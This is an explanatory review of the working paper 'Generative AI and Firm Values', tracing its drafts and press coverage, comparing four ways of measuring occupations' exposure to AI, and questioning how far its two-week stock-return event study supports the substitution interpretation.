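# "Generative AI and Firm Values": how it was received and how it compares with other studies of AI exposure

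## The paper, its press coverage and its use by other researchers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It reached the general public when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and economists soon asked which businesses would benefit. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) used share prices to study this question in *Generative AI and Firm Values*. They report that in the two weeks after the release, US companies whose employees do many tasks that ChatGPT could speed up gained about 5% in value relative to companies whose employees do few. Andrea Eisfeldt and Gregor Schubert teach finance at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Miao Ben Zhang teaches it at the University of Southern California.

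"Generative AI and Firm Values" defines exposure as the degree to which AI could affect the tasks in a job or firm, whether that helps or harms the workers. It calculates exposure from O*NET, the US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and from the mix of occupations at 2,518 listed firms. It then sorts the firms into fifths by exposure and forms an "Artificial Minus Human" (AMH) portfolio, which buys the most exposed fifth of stocks and sells short, or bets against, the least exposed fifth. The portfolio's return is the difference between the two groups' returns. The paper uses an event study, which estimates an event's effect on firms' value from unusual stock returns around its date.

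The 5% is the sum of daily gaps over the release day and the ten trading days after it. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) put the average AMH return at 0.44% a day after adjusting for market movements, which adds up to 4.8% over the eleven days. The 5% is also a relative gain, made while the US market fell by more than 4%. In a November 2023 draft of the paper, the most exposed fifth of firms earned 0.28% a day more than the market would predict, and the least exposed fifth earned 0.17% less. More than a third of the gap therefore came from firms with few exposed tasks falling behind.

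### Versions, authors and publication status

Eisfeldt and colleagues date their first public draft to May 9, 2023, when they posted it to SSRN, an online archive of papers. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, issued it as Working Paper 31222 the same month. That version describes two ways in which ChatGPT could raise a firm's expected profits. AI could replace workers' labor and cut costs (substitution), or it could make workers more productive and more valuable (complementarity). Share prices could rise in either case, and the authors wrote that they "do not take a stand" on which it was. They did not find gains in every industry. In real estate, rental and leasing, the more exposed firms did significantly worse than the less exposed. Finance companies did poorly as a group, although the more exposed among them beat the rest. The authors tentatively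 suggested that the losses arose because new entrants might use the same tools to displace established firms.

By October 2, 2023, Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2023) were offering "Evidence of substitutability" in slides for the Q Group, a forum for investment research. Much of the new evidence came from job advertisements. The new fourth author, Bledi Taska, then worked at Lightcast, a company that collects them. In the November draft, Eisfeldt and colleagues report that more exposed firms advertised fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release, particularly in exposed occupations, and that wages in the most exposed third of occupations fell by 1.2% relative to all others.

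A March 2024 draft added a finer test, using O*NET's division of a job's tasks into core tasks, which are critical to the job, and supplemental tasks, which are less relevant or important. Eisfeldt and colleagues suppose that AI able to do the core tasks can displace the whole occupation, whereas AI that does the supplemental tasks frees workers for more important ones. They put proofreaders and web developers in the first group, and financial managers and pharmacy aides in the second. They found that core-task exposure had a 75% larger effect on share prices than overall exposure, and now called substitution "the main mechanism".

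In ten months the authors went from taking no position to taking a firm one, although the stock-market result did not change. Most of what they added came from job advertisements, wages and profits after the release. A reader can accept the 5% figure and still doubt that it measures the value of replacing people. The 75% figure links the two, but it is evidence of substitution only if exposed core tasks identify the jobs that can be replaced. Advertising fell more for jobs with exposed core tasks, which gives that assumption some support.

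Some details also changed between versions. In May, the gap between more and less exposed firms within the same industry was about 0.4% a day; in November, with firms sorted into thirds instead of fifths, it was 0.28%. The May version described exposed firms as less profitable than others, while the November version associated exposure with a higher return on assets. Two copies dated March 2024 have different titles and cover different periods. *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) uses job-advertising data starting in January 2019, while the data in the copy with the original title start in January 2022. Both report the same 8% fall in advertisements for a standard step up in exposure, but anyone citing the labor findings should say which copy they used.

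The list of authors has changed twice. Taska was still listed on the title slide of a spring 2025 presentation (Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues, 2025), but the NBER's current page names only Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, and its abstract now argues for substitution. Schubert also named only Eisfeldt and Zhang as partners in the firm-level research in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), a talk given on May 19, 2026. An online catalogue of research on the economics of AI, partly annotated by machine, dates the paper's latest revision to January 2026. That date is consistent with the record at EconPapers, an index of economics papers, which still showed the 2023 abstract in March 2025. Until at least then, people who knew the paper from its NBER abstract would have seen no claim about substitution.

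No journal appears to have published "Generative AI and Firm Values". The NBER still lists it as a working paper and names no journal, and it is not among the selected research described on Zhang's USC Marshall page. The similarly titled *Generative AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2025) is a survey published in the *Annual Review of Financial Economics*. It covers the literature on ChatGPT and firm value, the exposure of financial occupations and the use of AI tools in research. It grew out of the same line of work as *AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2024), another NBER working paper.

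### Press coverage and the IBM hiring pause

The first newspaper article about the paper was Robin Wigglesworth's "The ChatGPT Shock", published in the *Financial Times* on May 8, 2023, a day before the date the authors give for posting the paper on SSRN. Its title echoes their description of ChatGPT's release as a technology shock. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in a post titled *Generative AI and firm values*, adding only the remark "A significant effect". On May 17 the authors made their case in *Barron's*, under the headline "Generative AI Will Reshape the Workforce. These Companies Are Most Exposed". Taska shared the byline, months before the drafts of the paper that list four authors. In June the American Society of Appraisers' *Generative AI and Firm Valuation* (2023) referred professional valuers to a column that the three original authors wrote for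 CEPR, a European network of economists.

More press coverage followed at the end of July. Betsy Morris's article in the *Wall Street Journal*, "As Generative AI Reshapes the Workforce, These Companies May Be Most Affected", had nearly the same headline as the *Barron's* piece. Both articles led with the ranking of companies and left the stock returns out of the headline. According to a Penn Today item of the same title, Daniel Rock of the Wharton School commented on the results in the *Journal*. Rock is one of the four researchers whose scheme for scoring tasks the paper adopts.

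Carly Wanna's August 2 article for Bloomberg was headlined "AI Study Says Stocks Already Pricing a Job-Replacement Premium". The headline went further than the May draft, whose authors had declined to say whether investors were pricing replacement or assistance. They would have been more comfortable with the headline two months later. Schubert has since complained that public discussion often distorts the word "exposure". He told the Atlanta Fed audience that it means only a potential use of the technology, which "could be good or bad" for the worker.

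Johan Moreno's article in *Forbes*, published on July 30, was headlined "Generative AI Exposure Widens Return Gap Between Tech And Traditional Firms", but "Generative AI and Firm Values" had already reported the gap within industries in its May draft. Among the 100 largest US companies, Eisfeldt and colleagues place the manufacturer 3M and the financial-data company S&P Global near the top for exposure, and Tesla near the bottom with Walmart and Starbucks. In March 2024 they excluded both the information sector and the professional, scientific and technical services sector, and they write that the AMH returns "remain the same". *Forbes* had some basis for linking exposure to technology, since average exposure in those two sectors is about 13 percentage points higher than in hotels and restaurants. But if the return gap survives without technology firms, the difference between technology and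 traditional firms cannot fully explain it.

UCLA's own magazine also confused product exposure, which comes from what a firm sells, with labor exposure, which comes from the tasks its employees do. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*, from July 2023, opens with Nvidia, up 150% since ChatGPT's release, and Meta, up 142%, before turning to the paper. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI runs, so its rise reflects product exposure, whereas the AMH portfolio sorts firms by labor exposure. The magazine also reported that the portfolio gained 9.4% from the release to March 31, 2023. About half of that gain came in the first two weeks.

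IBM was the most widely repeated example from the paper. Bloomberg reported on May 1, 2023 that the company would pause hiring for about 7,800 back-office jobs that AI could do. UCLA Anderson Review put this at 30% of IBM's back-office jobs. Eight days later, the authors released a draft of "Generative AI and Firm Values" in which IBM ranked first for exposure among the 100 largest US companies. They mentioned the coincidence in a footnote and had moved it into the main text by March 2024. The news cannot have shaped the ranking, which is based on employment records from March 2022. Still, a single announcement is slight evidence for a measure that covers more than 2,500 firms, and it illustrates the replacement of workers, a question the first draft left open. UCLA Anderson Review also overstated the ranking when it called IBM the most exposed of all companies on the New York Stock Exchange.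 The authors had claimed first place for IBM only among the largest firms.

### Citations and later use

Counts of the paper's academic citations vary widely. EconPapers listed six on a page updated on March 19, 2025. By June 2026 its sister site IDEAS named twelve citing works, the only ones a reader can check by name. IDEAS uses software to extract citations from other papers' references, and its list probably misses many. At about the same time, the catalogue of AI economics listed 109 citations without giving a source.

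Judging by their titles, five of the twelve are about finance, including Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who use ChatGPT outages to study whether generative AI helps investors trade, and Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, who use AI to find corporate risks in transcripts. Four are about work and pay, including Demirci, Hannane and Zhu on online freelancers and Chen, Ge and colleagues on China's labor market. The remaining three are about marketing, small businesses and ChatGPT as a policy adviser. None of the titles mentions a new test of the two-week stock return. This range of topics suggests that many researchers cite the paper as background, for the general point that ChatGPT mattered to companies, so the number of citations is weak evidence that the central estimate is right.

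Investment professionals have taken more interest in the return itself, but they sometimes omit its two-week limit. LeCompte's *Impact of AI on Stock Valuations*, a digest for investors, gives average daily returns of 0.40% for the most exposed firms within industries and −0.25% for the least exposed, over the period from November 15, 2022 to March 31, 2023. Those dates are the span of the data, but the daily returns are for the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. A gap of 0.65 percentage points a day over the 84 trading days from the release to the end of March would add up to about 55%, while the AMH portfolio, which compares firms across industries, gained 9.4%. The mistake is easy to make because the May 2023 abstract gave 0.4% a day "following the release of ChatGPT" with no end date, and the two-week limit appeared only in the body of the paper.

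A later digest by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, correctly reports the two-week window and warns that this choice is open to challenge. It is less careful with the finding that exposed firms gained more if they were rich in data. Mirova reports that staff skilled in handling data amplified returns more than access to data did, with a coefficient "56 times higher", but that ratio is meaningful only if both variables are measured on the same scale.

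In a December 2024 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Eisfeldt and Schubert summarize their paper and limit the return of 0.44% a day to two weeks. They add that firms cut hiring for the most exposed roles, especially where AI affects the core tasks. They also write that the first price reaction "likely only reflected a fraction" of the value to come. The event study cannot support this forecast, because stock prices already reflect what investors expect, and a further rise would require investors to have expected too little.

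The exposure scores may remain useful for longer than the stock-market argument. Schubert offers them for download, by occupation and by firm, so other researchers can use them without accepting that argument. At the Atlanta Fed, Schubert used them to study which firms go on to advertise for AI skills. Schubert also made a rough calculation, multiplying each occupation's wage bill by the share of its tasks that are exposed and by an assumed productivity gain of 50%. The total is about $1 trillion a year for the AI of 2023. Schubert called such estimates "ultimately wrong in the long run", and this one assumes that firms use AI for every task where it could help.

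Schubert, Zhang and Michael Blank of Stanford have since applied the approach to households instead of jobs. They scored websites by whether a chatbot could replace what people do there, and found that about 11% of browsing time went to highly exposed sites. Households whose earlier browsing gave them high scores were more likely to start using ChatGPT. This is evidence that scores of this type can predict who uses the technology, but the AMH portfolio was built from a different set of scores.

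## Four ways to measure exposure to AI

Stocks are chosen for the AMH portfolio by their AI exposure scores, so how informative the portfolio is depends on how good those scores are. By early 2023 economists had several ways of scoring exposure to AI. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated the tasks that make up each job. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) rated the abilities that a job requires. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2020) compared job descriptions with patents. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt and colleagues) adopted the task ratings and extended them from occupations to firms.

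| Measure | What it scores | Who or what does the scoring | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | People who know language models well, and GPT-4 | AI could halve the time that many of the job's tasks take |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities, such as oral comprehension | Respondents to a crowd-sourced survey | The job relies on abilities closely related to what AI does |
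| Webb | The wording of tasks | A text-matching program | Many AI patents describe similar actions |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks, then occupations, then firms | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Many of the firm's employees do tasks that AI could speed up |

### Time saved on tasks

Eloundou and colleagues ask whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let an average worker finish a task in half the time with no loss of quality. Quality counts as unchanged if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task has direct exposure if a chatbot alone is enough. It has indirect exposure if someone would first have to build software around the model, for example to search a company's documents. All other tasks have no exposure. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it because raters find it easy to interpret.

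Three scores combine the ratings. The α score is the share of a job's tasks with direct exposure, and is a lower bound. The ζ score also counts every task with indirect exposure, and is an upper bound. The β score, which the paper uses most, counts an indirect task as half a direct one. According to the human raters, only 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed under α, but up to 49% do under ζ. The share under β is 19%, which is the paper's best-known figure.

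The human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the technology but not most of the jobs. GPT-4 separately rated all 19,265 tasks in O\*NET. The people and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure about 81% of the time, compared with the roughly 75% expected by chance, given that each marked about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22, which implies that GPT-4 also marked roughly a third of the tasks that the people had marked. The correlation rose to 0.65 under ζ, which also counts indirect exposure. Averaging over an occupation's tasks also evens out many of the differences.

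### Abilities and patents

Felten and colleagues start from ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation and language modeling. O\*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, from inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness, and a crowd-sourced survey supplied ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. The exposure of ability j is a weighted sum of those ratings:

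A_j = Σ_i (w_i × x_ij)

Here x_ij is the rating that links application i to ability j, and w_i is the weight of the application. The score for occupation k is then an average over its abilities:

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) ÷ Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

L_jk and I_jk are O\*NET's figures for how prevalent and how important the ability is in that occupation. The result ranks occupations and does not estimate how much time AI would save. The original 2021 index gave every application a weight of 1. To adapt it to ChatGPT, the researchers set every weight to zero except the one for language modeling.

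This hardly changed the scores overall (the two versions have a correlation of 0.979), but it changed the top of the list considerably. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries led the original index, while telemarketers lead the language version, and 14 of its top 20 occupations are college teachers of various subjects. Only four occupations appear in both top 20s, so a list of the "most exposed jobs" is much less stable than the scores behind it.

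Webb's method compares AI patents with job tasks, without relying on anyone's judgment of what AI can do. A program extracts verb-noun pairs from the patents' titles and looks for matching pairs in task descriptions. If many patents mention diagnosing disease, for instance, jobs that involve diagnosing disease score higher. Webb built separate scores for robots and for ordinary software. A high AI score indicates what inventors have been working on, which may differ from what a product on sale can do. Webb's paper also predates ChatGPT, so its patents reflect an earlier generation of AI.

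### From tasks to firms

Eisfeldt and colleagues kept the time-saving rubric but used a different rater, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4. They gave it a description of the three categories and two sample answers, then submitted each of the 19,265 tasks with the title of its occupation. The model scored each task 1 for direct exposure, 0.5 for indirect exposure or 0 for none, and briefly explained its choice. Adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scored 1, reviewing a food service manager's financial transactions scored 0.5, and connecting heating equipment scored 0. Eisfeldt and colleagues stress that the model needed no special insight into its own abilities, because the rubric listed them.

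Repeated runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave very similar answers and agreed with each other more than the human research assistants did. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and one of the paper's examples looks doubtful. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a 1 to the fundraiser's task of developing and maintaining media contact lists because it could learn to do this in training. Keeping such a list current requires recent facts, and the original rubric of Eloundou and colleagues classifies tasks that depend on retrieving recent facts as only indirectly exposed.

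GPT-3.5 Turbo also rated fewer tasks as exposed than the earlier raters did. It labeled 14% of tasks as directly exposed, the same share as GPT-4, but only 22% as indirectly exposed, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 32% for the human raters. The weaker model, the different prompt or the treatment of tasks that need image software could each explain the gap. If the shortfall is similar across firms, it does not affect the AMH portfolio, which depends only on how firms rank.

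The step from tasks to occupations is a simple average:

X_O = Σ X_T ÷ N_O

X_T is the score of each task in occupation O, and N_O is the number of tasks. An occupation with ten tasks, three with direct exposure and four with indirect exposure, scores (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the tasks are weighted equally, its β score is also 0.5, its α is 0.3 and its ζ is 0.7.

In most of their analysis, Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Suppose five of the ten tasks are core, including the three with direct exposure, and the four with indirect exposure are supplemental. The β score then rises slightly, to 0.53. Eisfeldt and colleagues weight all tasks equally in their main measure. Equal weights can produce odd results. For example, Eloundou's team found that barbers came out as fairly exposed, presumably because bookkeeping and advice count as much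 as cutting hair.

The step from occupations to firms is the paper's main addition to the method. Eisfeldt and colleagues take each firm's mix of occupations from Revelio Labs, a company that collects job titles and employers from LinkedIn and other online profiles. The firm's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by employment:

X_f = Σ_O (s_fO × X_O)

Here s_fO is the share of firm f's employees who work in occupation O. If computer programmers score 0.85 and telecom line installers score 0, a firm with 40% programmers and 60% installers scores 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.34. That is close to the average firm's 0.35, and four-fifths of firms score between 0.27 and 0.44. A firm where every job scored 0.34 would get the same score, even though the first firm might manage with far fewer programmers while the second might only save everyone a little time.

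The average of 0.35 is rather high. Nationally, white-collar occupations average 0.40 and blue-collar and service occupations 0.09, so a firm with typical jobs of both kinds would need about 84% white-collar staff to reach 0.35. Some listed firms have that high a share of office workers, but the data may also overstate the share, because office workers are more likely than warehouse or kitchen staff to have a LinkedIn profile.

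The score also depends on the choice to weight occupations by headcount. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes a similar measure for Canadian firms but weights each occupation by its share of the payroll. If the programmers in the example earn twice as much as the installers, they account for 57% of the payroll, and the firm's score rises from 0.34 to 0.49. Payroll weights seem better suited to a study of labor costs and firm value, because saving an hour of expensive work is worth more. Exposed jobs tend to pay well, so payroll weights would also raise the scores of many other firms, which makes the effect on the ranking harder to predict.

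Labaschin and colleagues have since extended the original task scores to firms as well, in a 2025 paper.

### Where the scores agree and differ

AI exposure is generally higher in office work than in manual work, whichever measure one uses. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers. Exposure rises with pay in their data, in the index of Felten and colleagues and in the scores of Eisfeldt and colleagues. Telemarketers rank at or near the top in the language version of the ability index and in the GPT-3.5 Turbo scores.

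The methods can give different results for the same job, such as college teaching. Teaching literature or law draws heavily on verbal abilities, so these jobs rank near the top of the ability index. A task rater instead looks at the teacher's tasks, some of which are done face to face. The time-saving rubric assigns no exposure to tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, so GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mentoring new faculty a 0.

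Agyekum finds a correlation of 0.848 between the β scores and the original 2021 ability index across 889 occupations, so either score accounts for about 72% of the variation in the other. Most of Agyekum's results come from simulated firms, but this one compares two sets of published scores. It seems to conflict with a test in *GPTs are GPTs*, where Eloundou and colleagues found little or no link between their scores and a 2018 version of the ability index. That test, however, held constant several other measures, including scores for robots, routine work and manual work. The two results are compatible if much of the correlation reflects the difference between desk jobs and physical jobs, which the other measures already capture. In that case, the high correlation is little evidence that the two scores rank accountants, lawyers and programmers in the same order.

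Webb's scores show a similar pattern. In the same test, moving from the bottom to the top of Webb's AI ranking goes with an increase of only about 0.08 in the GPT-4 rating, while the same move in the robot ranking goes with a fall of about 0.37. Knowing that robots cannot do a job is therefore more useful for predicting whether a language model could speed it up than knowing that AI patents mention it.

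Webb reached a different result on routine office work from the later studies. Eisfeldt and colleagues find that exposure to generative AI is higher in jobs that involve either non-routine analysis or routine mental work, such as record-keeping. They note that Webb, using a similar regression, found only the link with analysis. The results could both be right, because the technologies differ. The AI in Webb's patents was largely built to predict and classify, while ChatGPT drafts and edits text, which is much of a clerk's work. Measures of AI exposure from before 2022 are therefore not interchangeable with measures of exposure to generative AI, even when the two correlate well overall.

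### Exposure and actual use

In the Atlanta Fed talk, Schubert distinguished between theoretical exposure, adoption and economic value. Bick, Blandin and colleagues measured how far exposure and adoption diverge in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed US workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did and which of those they used generative AI for. Exposure scores, including those of Eloundou, Felten and Webb, explained 5% to 53% of the differences in use across occupations, depending on the score.

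Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure predicts, which Bick and colleagues suggest may be due to modest technology skills or to rules on privacy and compliance. A company with a large back office could therefore have a high exposure score but gain little from AI, at least at first. Workers with a lot of autonomy tend to use AI more than predicted. In most occupations fewer than half of workers use it at all, so people with the same job, and therefore the same exposure score, often differ in whether they use it.

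Records of what people ask chatbots are also an imperfect measure of exposure. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. One reason is that the software that sorts the chats usually has no information about the user's occupation. It classified more than 15% of OpenAI's chats as editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. People in other occupations who edit do so as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report.

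Low use today does not undermine a study of share prices, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect years ahead. The scores need only identify the firms that will eventually benefit, and there is some evidence that they do. In their first draft, Eisfeldt and colleagues report that more exposed firms talked more about generative AI in their earnings calls after ChatGPT's release, even outside the technology sectors. The same firms did not talk more about engineering, which suggests that they were not simply discussing all technology more. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed audience that by the end of 2024 more exposed firms also mentioned generative AI skills in a larger share of their job advertisements. This link was stronger where the workforce already had technology skills, so firms seem to differ in their ability to act on their exposure.

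### Does the rubric favor substitution?

Exposure scores are not meant to show whether AI helps or harms workers. Felten and colleagues give the example of a telemarketer, whose score is the same whether a language model suggests replies during a call or makes the call itself.

In *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, Dessaint (2025) questions whether the time-saving rubric is neutral. If a task counts as exposed when AI lets someone do the same work in half the time, the method may select tasks where AI is more likely to replace labor than to complement it. The conclusion that AI substitutes for workers would then follow partly from the definition of exposure.

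The rubric's wording lends this objection some support. It measures only time saved at equal quality, so a tool that made a doctor's diagnoses more accurate but no faster would score 0. A tool that let an employee take on a new task would also score 0, because O\*NET lists only existing tasks. Those are two of the main ways a technology can make workers more valuable. On the other hand, saving time does not by itself eliminate jobs. If lawyers can draft contracts twice as fast and clients respond to lower prices by ordering twice as many, the firm needs just as many lawyers.

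Dessaint sees no easy fix, but suggests using a country without access to ChatGPT as a control, which could help researchers tell whether ChatGPT caused the changes in exposed firms. This would not remove the bias in the rubric, since researchers would still be scoring the same tasks in the same way.

The paper partly addresses this by dividing tasks into core and supplemental. In the ten-task example, the three directly exposed tasks were core and the four indirectly exposed tasks were supplemental, so supplemental tasks supplied 2 of the 5 points of exposure, or 40%. If the direct tasks were supplemental and the indirect ones core, the supplemental share would be 60%, but the overall score would still be 0.5. By the paper's reasoning about core tasks, AI would replace workers more readily in the first job than in the second.

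This adds information that the overall score lacks, but it has two limits. It divides only the tasks that passed the time-saving test, so it still leaves out those where AI improves quality or creates new work. O\*NET's labels also fit the theory imperfectly. Schubert's examples of supplemental work at the Atlanta Fed were taking meeting notes and formatting documents, which few people would miss. But O\*NET also classes monitoring budgets and payroll as supplemental for food service managers, and an owner might well hire fewer managers if software did that work.

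### Scores made for the models of 2023

The rubric describes a model that can handle about 2,000 words of context and has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. Eloundou and colleagues therefore classed summarizing longer documents and looking up recent information as indirect exposure. Chatbots now do both routinely. If all four indirect tasks in the ten-task example became directly exposed, the occupation's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, which equals its ζ score. Tasks that scored 0 could also become exposed, but the 2023 ratings don't indicate which ones will. Schubert accepts that estimates of this kind are "almost immediately out of date".

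In principle, a study of December 2022 should use old scores, because it aims to capture what investors could have known at the time. But even the 2023 scores contain some hindsight. Eloundou and colleagues wrote their rubric with GPT-4's abilities in mind, and OpenAI released that model on March 14, 2023, three months after the two-week window closed.

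## What two weeks of stock returns can show

For the paper's main result, Eisfeldt and colleagues used the exposure scores only to sort stocks. They divided US stocks into five portfolios by exposure on November 29, 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, and weighted the companies in each portfolio by market value. They followed the portfolios over the eleven trading days from November 30 to December 14.

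| Test | AMH return per day | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.45% | 3.53 |
| Adjusted for the market | 0.44% | 4.70 |
| Adjusted for five factors | 0.35% | 3.85 |
| Five factors, without the tech sectors | 0.38% | 4.77 |
| Market-adjusted, November 29 to December 7 | 0.27% | 2.96 |
| Market-adjusted, November 29 to December 21 | 0.28% | 3.09 |
| Market-adjusted, about two weeks on either side of the event | −0.07% | −0.72 |

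The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 rarely arise by chance. The five factors are the market and four patterns in stock returns related to company size, cheapness, profitability and investment.

Returns did not rise steadily with exposure. The second most exposed fifth of firms slightly trailed the market, and after the five-factor adjustment the second least exposed fifth did almost as well as the most exposed (0.13% a day against 0.17%). The result therefore depends on the most and least exposed fifths.

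Interpreting the gap in returns as the value of replacing workers assumes that no other news affected the two groups differently, that the gain came through labor rather than products, and that the standard errors are about right. It also assumes that expected profits moved the prices and that those profits would come from replacing workers.

### Other news in the same eleven days

A price change between two dates reflects everything investors learned in between, as Andrews and Farboodi note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a study of bond markets. During these eleven days, investors also received news about interest rates and inflation. On November 30, the day ChatGPT came out, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said at the Brookings Institution that the Fed might slow its interest-rate increases as soon as December, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. On December 13, the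 government reported that inflation had fallen to 7.1%, less than forecasters expected. The next day, the Fed raised rates by half a point, after four increases of three-quarters of a point.

Eisfeldt and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that other events could affect returns. They chose two weeks as a compromise between limiting that risk and giving investors time to work out what ChatGPT meant, guided by the volume of Twitter posts about ChatGPT. Neither Dessaint nor Paul Whelan, a finance researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, mentioned the Fed news when discussing the paper at conferences in 2025.

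Interest-rate news could affect the two groups' returns differently because lower rates most increase the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. Exposed firms tend to have high market values relative to their assets, often a sign that investors expect growth. The factor adjustments should remove some of this effect, and the five-factor version shrinks the gap by about a fifth. But the adjustments rely on how each portfolio moved with the factors over the previous six months, and none of the factors directly measures sensitivity to interest rates.

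The comparison with neighboring weeks shows that exposed firms were not already outperforming, but it is a weak test of the Fed explanation because those weeks had neither a monthly consumer-price report nor a Fed decision. A better comparison would be November 10, when a surprisingly low inflation figure sent the S&P 500 up by more than 5%. If the AMH portfolio also jumped that day, three weeks before ChatGPT was released, the Fed explanation would be much more plausible.

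The timing of the gain is evidence against interest rates as the explanation, however, because most of it appears to have come after long-term rates stopped falling. Based on the daily averages, the portfolio gained about 1.9% from November 29 to December 7 and nearly 5% over the full event window. Unless November 29 was an unusual day, about 3 percentage points of the gain came between December 8 and 14. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from about 3.75% to 3.4% by December 7, then rose to 3.5%.

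That timing also fits a little awkwardly with ChatGPT as the cause. Twitter mentions of it passed 100,000 a day within days of the release and had fallen to about half that by the end of the window. In their first draft, Eisfeldt and colleagues suggested that the information took time to reach share prices. This is plausible for a new kind of product whose effects on payrolls nobody had worked out. But a longer delay would also have given investors time to react to more of the other news.

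Some of that news concerned single companies, and a large company can strongly affect the return of a portfolio weighted by market value. Tesla, worth $390 billion, was the largest of the 15 least exposed companies among the top 100. Its shares fell about 13% over the eleven days, while Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, sold billions of dollars' worth of Tesla stock. If Tesla made up a tenth of the least exposed portfolio, it accounted for 1.3 percentage points of that portfolio's loss of about 1.9%. Weighting the companies equally, or dropping the largest ones one at a time, would show how much the result depends on single companies.

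A second event on different dates would help even more. Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there from March 31 to April 28, 2023, and Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues used the ban as a natural experiment. They found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI lost value relative to less exposed ones. This is what one would expect if investors valued access to the technology, and US monetary policy in December 2022 cannot explain it. The result does not show whether the value came from replacing workers or assisting them. The ban also came after months of publicity, when investors had much firmer views about AI.

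### Labor or products

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, so it stood to gain from ChatGPT through its products as well as its workforce. It also accounts for almost half the combined value of the 15 most exposed companies among the top 100. Leaving out the two tech sectors, which removes Microsoft, raises the five-factor return slightly, to 0.38% a day.

This test still includes the chip makers, because the industry codes class them as manufacturers. Seven of the 15 most exposed large companies remain after the two sectors are excluded, and Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm and AMD make up about two-thirds of the seven companies' combined value. The portfolio also holds many smaller firms, but it still includes the companies with the most obvious product exposure.

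Sorting firms within industries has a similar weakness. Eisfeldt and colleagues split each industry into thirds by exposure and found a market-adjusted gap of 0.31% a day, about the same as when they split all firms into thirds (0.30%). But one of those industries, computer and electronic products, includes Nvidia, the defense company Northrop Grumman and the medical-device maker Boston Scientific. Nvidia has by far the highest exposure of the three, so a comparison within this industry can still be between an AI chip company and a pacemaker company. Eisfeldt and colleagues repeated the test with industries defined by how firms describe their products in annual reports, which should separate such businesses better. The gap was again 0.31%, and 0.23% after the five-factor adjustment (t = 2.57).

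"Generative AI and Firm Values" also measured product exposure directly, in four ways: GPT-3.5 Turbo's reading of each firm's annual report, a count of AI keywords in those reports, a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to benefit soon from AI, and the share of employees with AI skills. Three of the four predicted higher returns when tested one at a time. Firms on the Goldman Sachs list, for example, gained about 4 percentage points more than others in their industry with the same labor exposure. But the list dates from August 2023, so it draws on months of hindsight about which stocks AI had lifted.

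With all four controls, a firm whose labor exposure was one standard deviation (about 8 percentage points) higher gained 1.4 percentage points more over the event. "Generative AI and Firm Values" calls this a modest reduction from its headline estimate of 1.7, which has no product controls. But the 1.7 compares firms across industries, while the 1.4 compares firms within them. Without product controls, the within-industry estimate is 2.2 points, so the estimate falls by more than a third. Some of this fall could come from missing data, since the final regression covers 1,374 firms instead of 2,080. The remaining effect has a t-statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Labor exposure probably had an effect of its own, but these tests leave its size quite uncertain.

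### Standard errors when stocks move together

A regression on 2,085 firms provides less evidence than 2,085 independent observations would, because every firm's return comes from the same eleven days and similar firms respond to the same news. If software companies rise together after an inflation report, a hundred of them provide little more information than a few.

The mathematics is simple for an average. If n returns have the same variance and an average correlation of r with one another, the variance of their mean is larger than it would be for independent returns by a factor of

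1 + (n − 1) × r

With 400 stocks and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 5, so the true standard error is about 2.2 times the one that assumes independence. A t-statistic of 2.6 would shrink to 1.2. The correction for a regression is more complicated because it depends on whether firms with similar exposure scores move together, which they very likely do.

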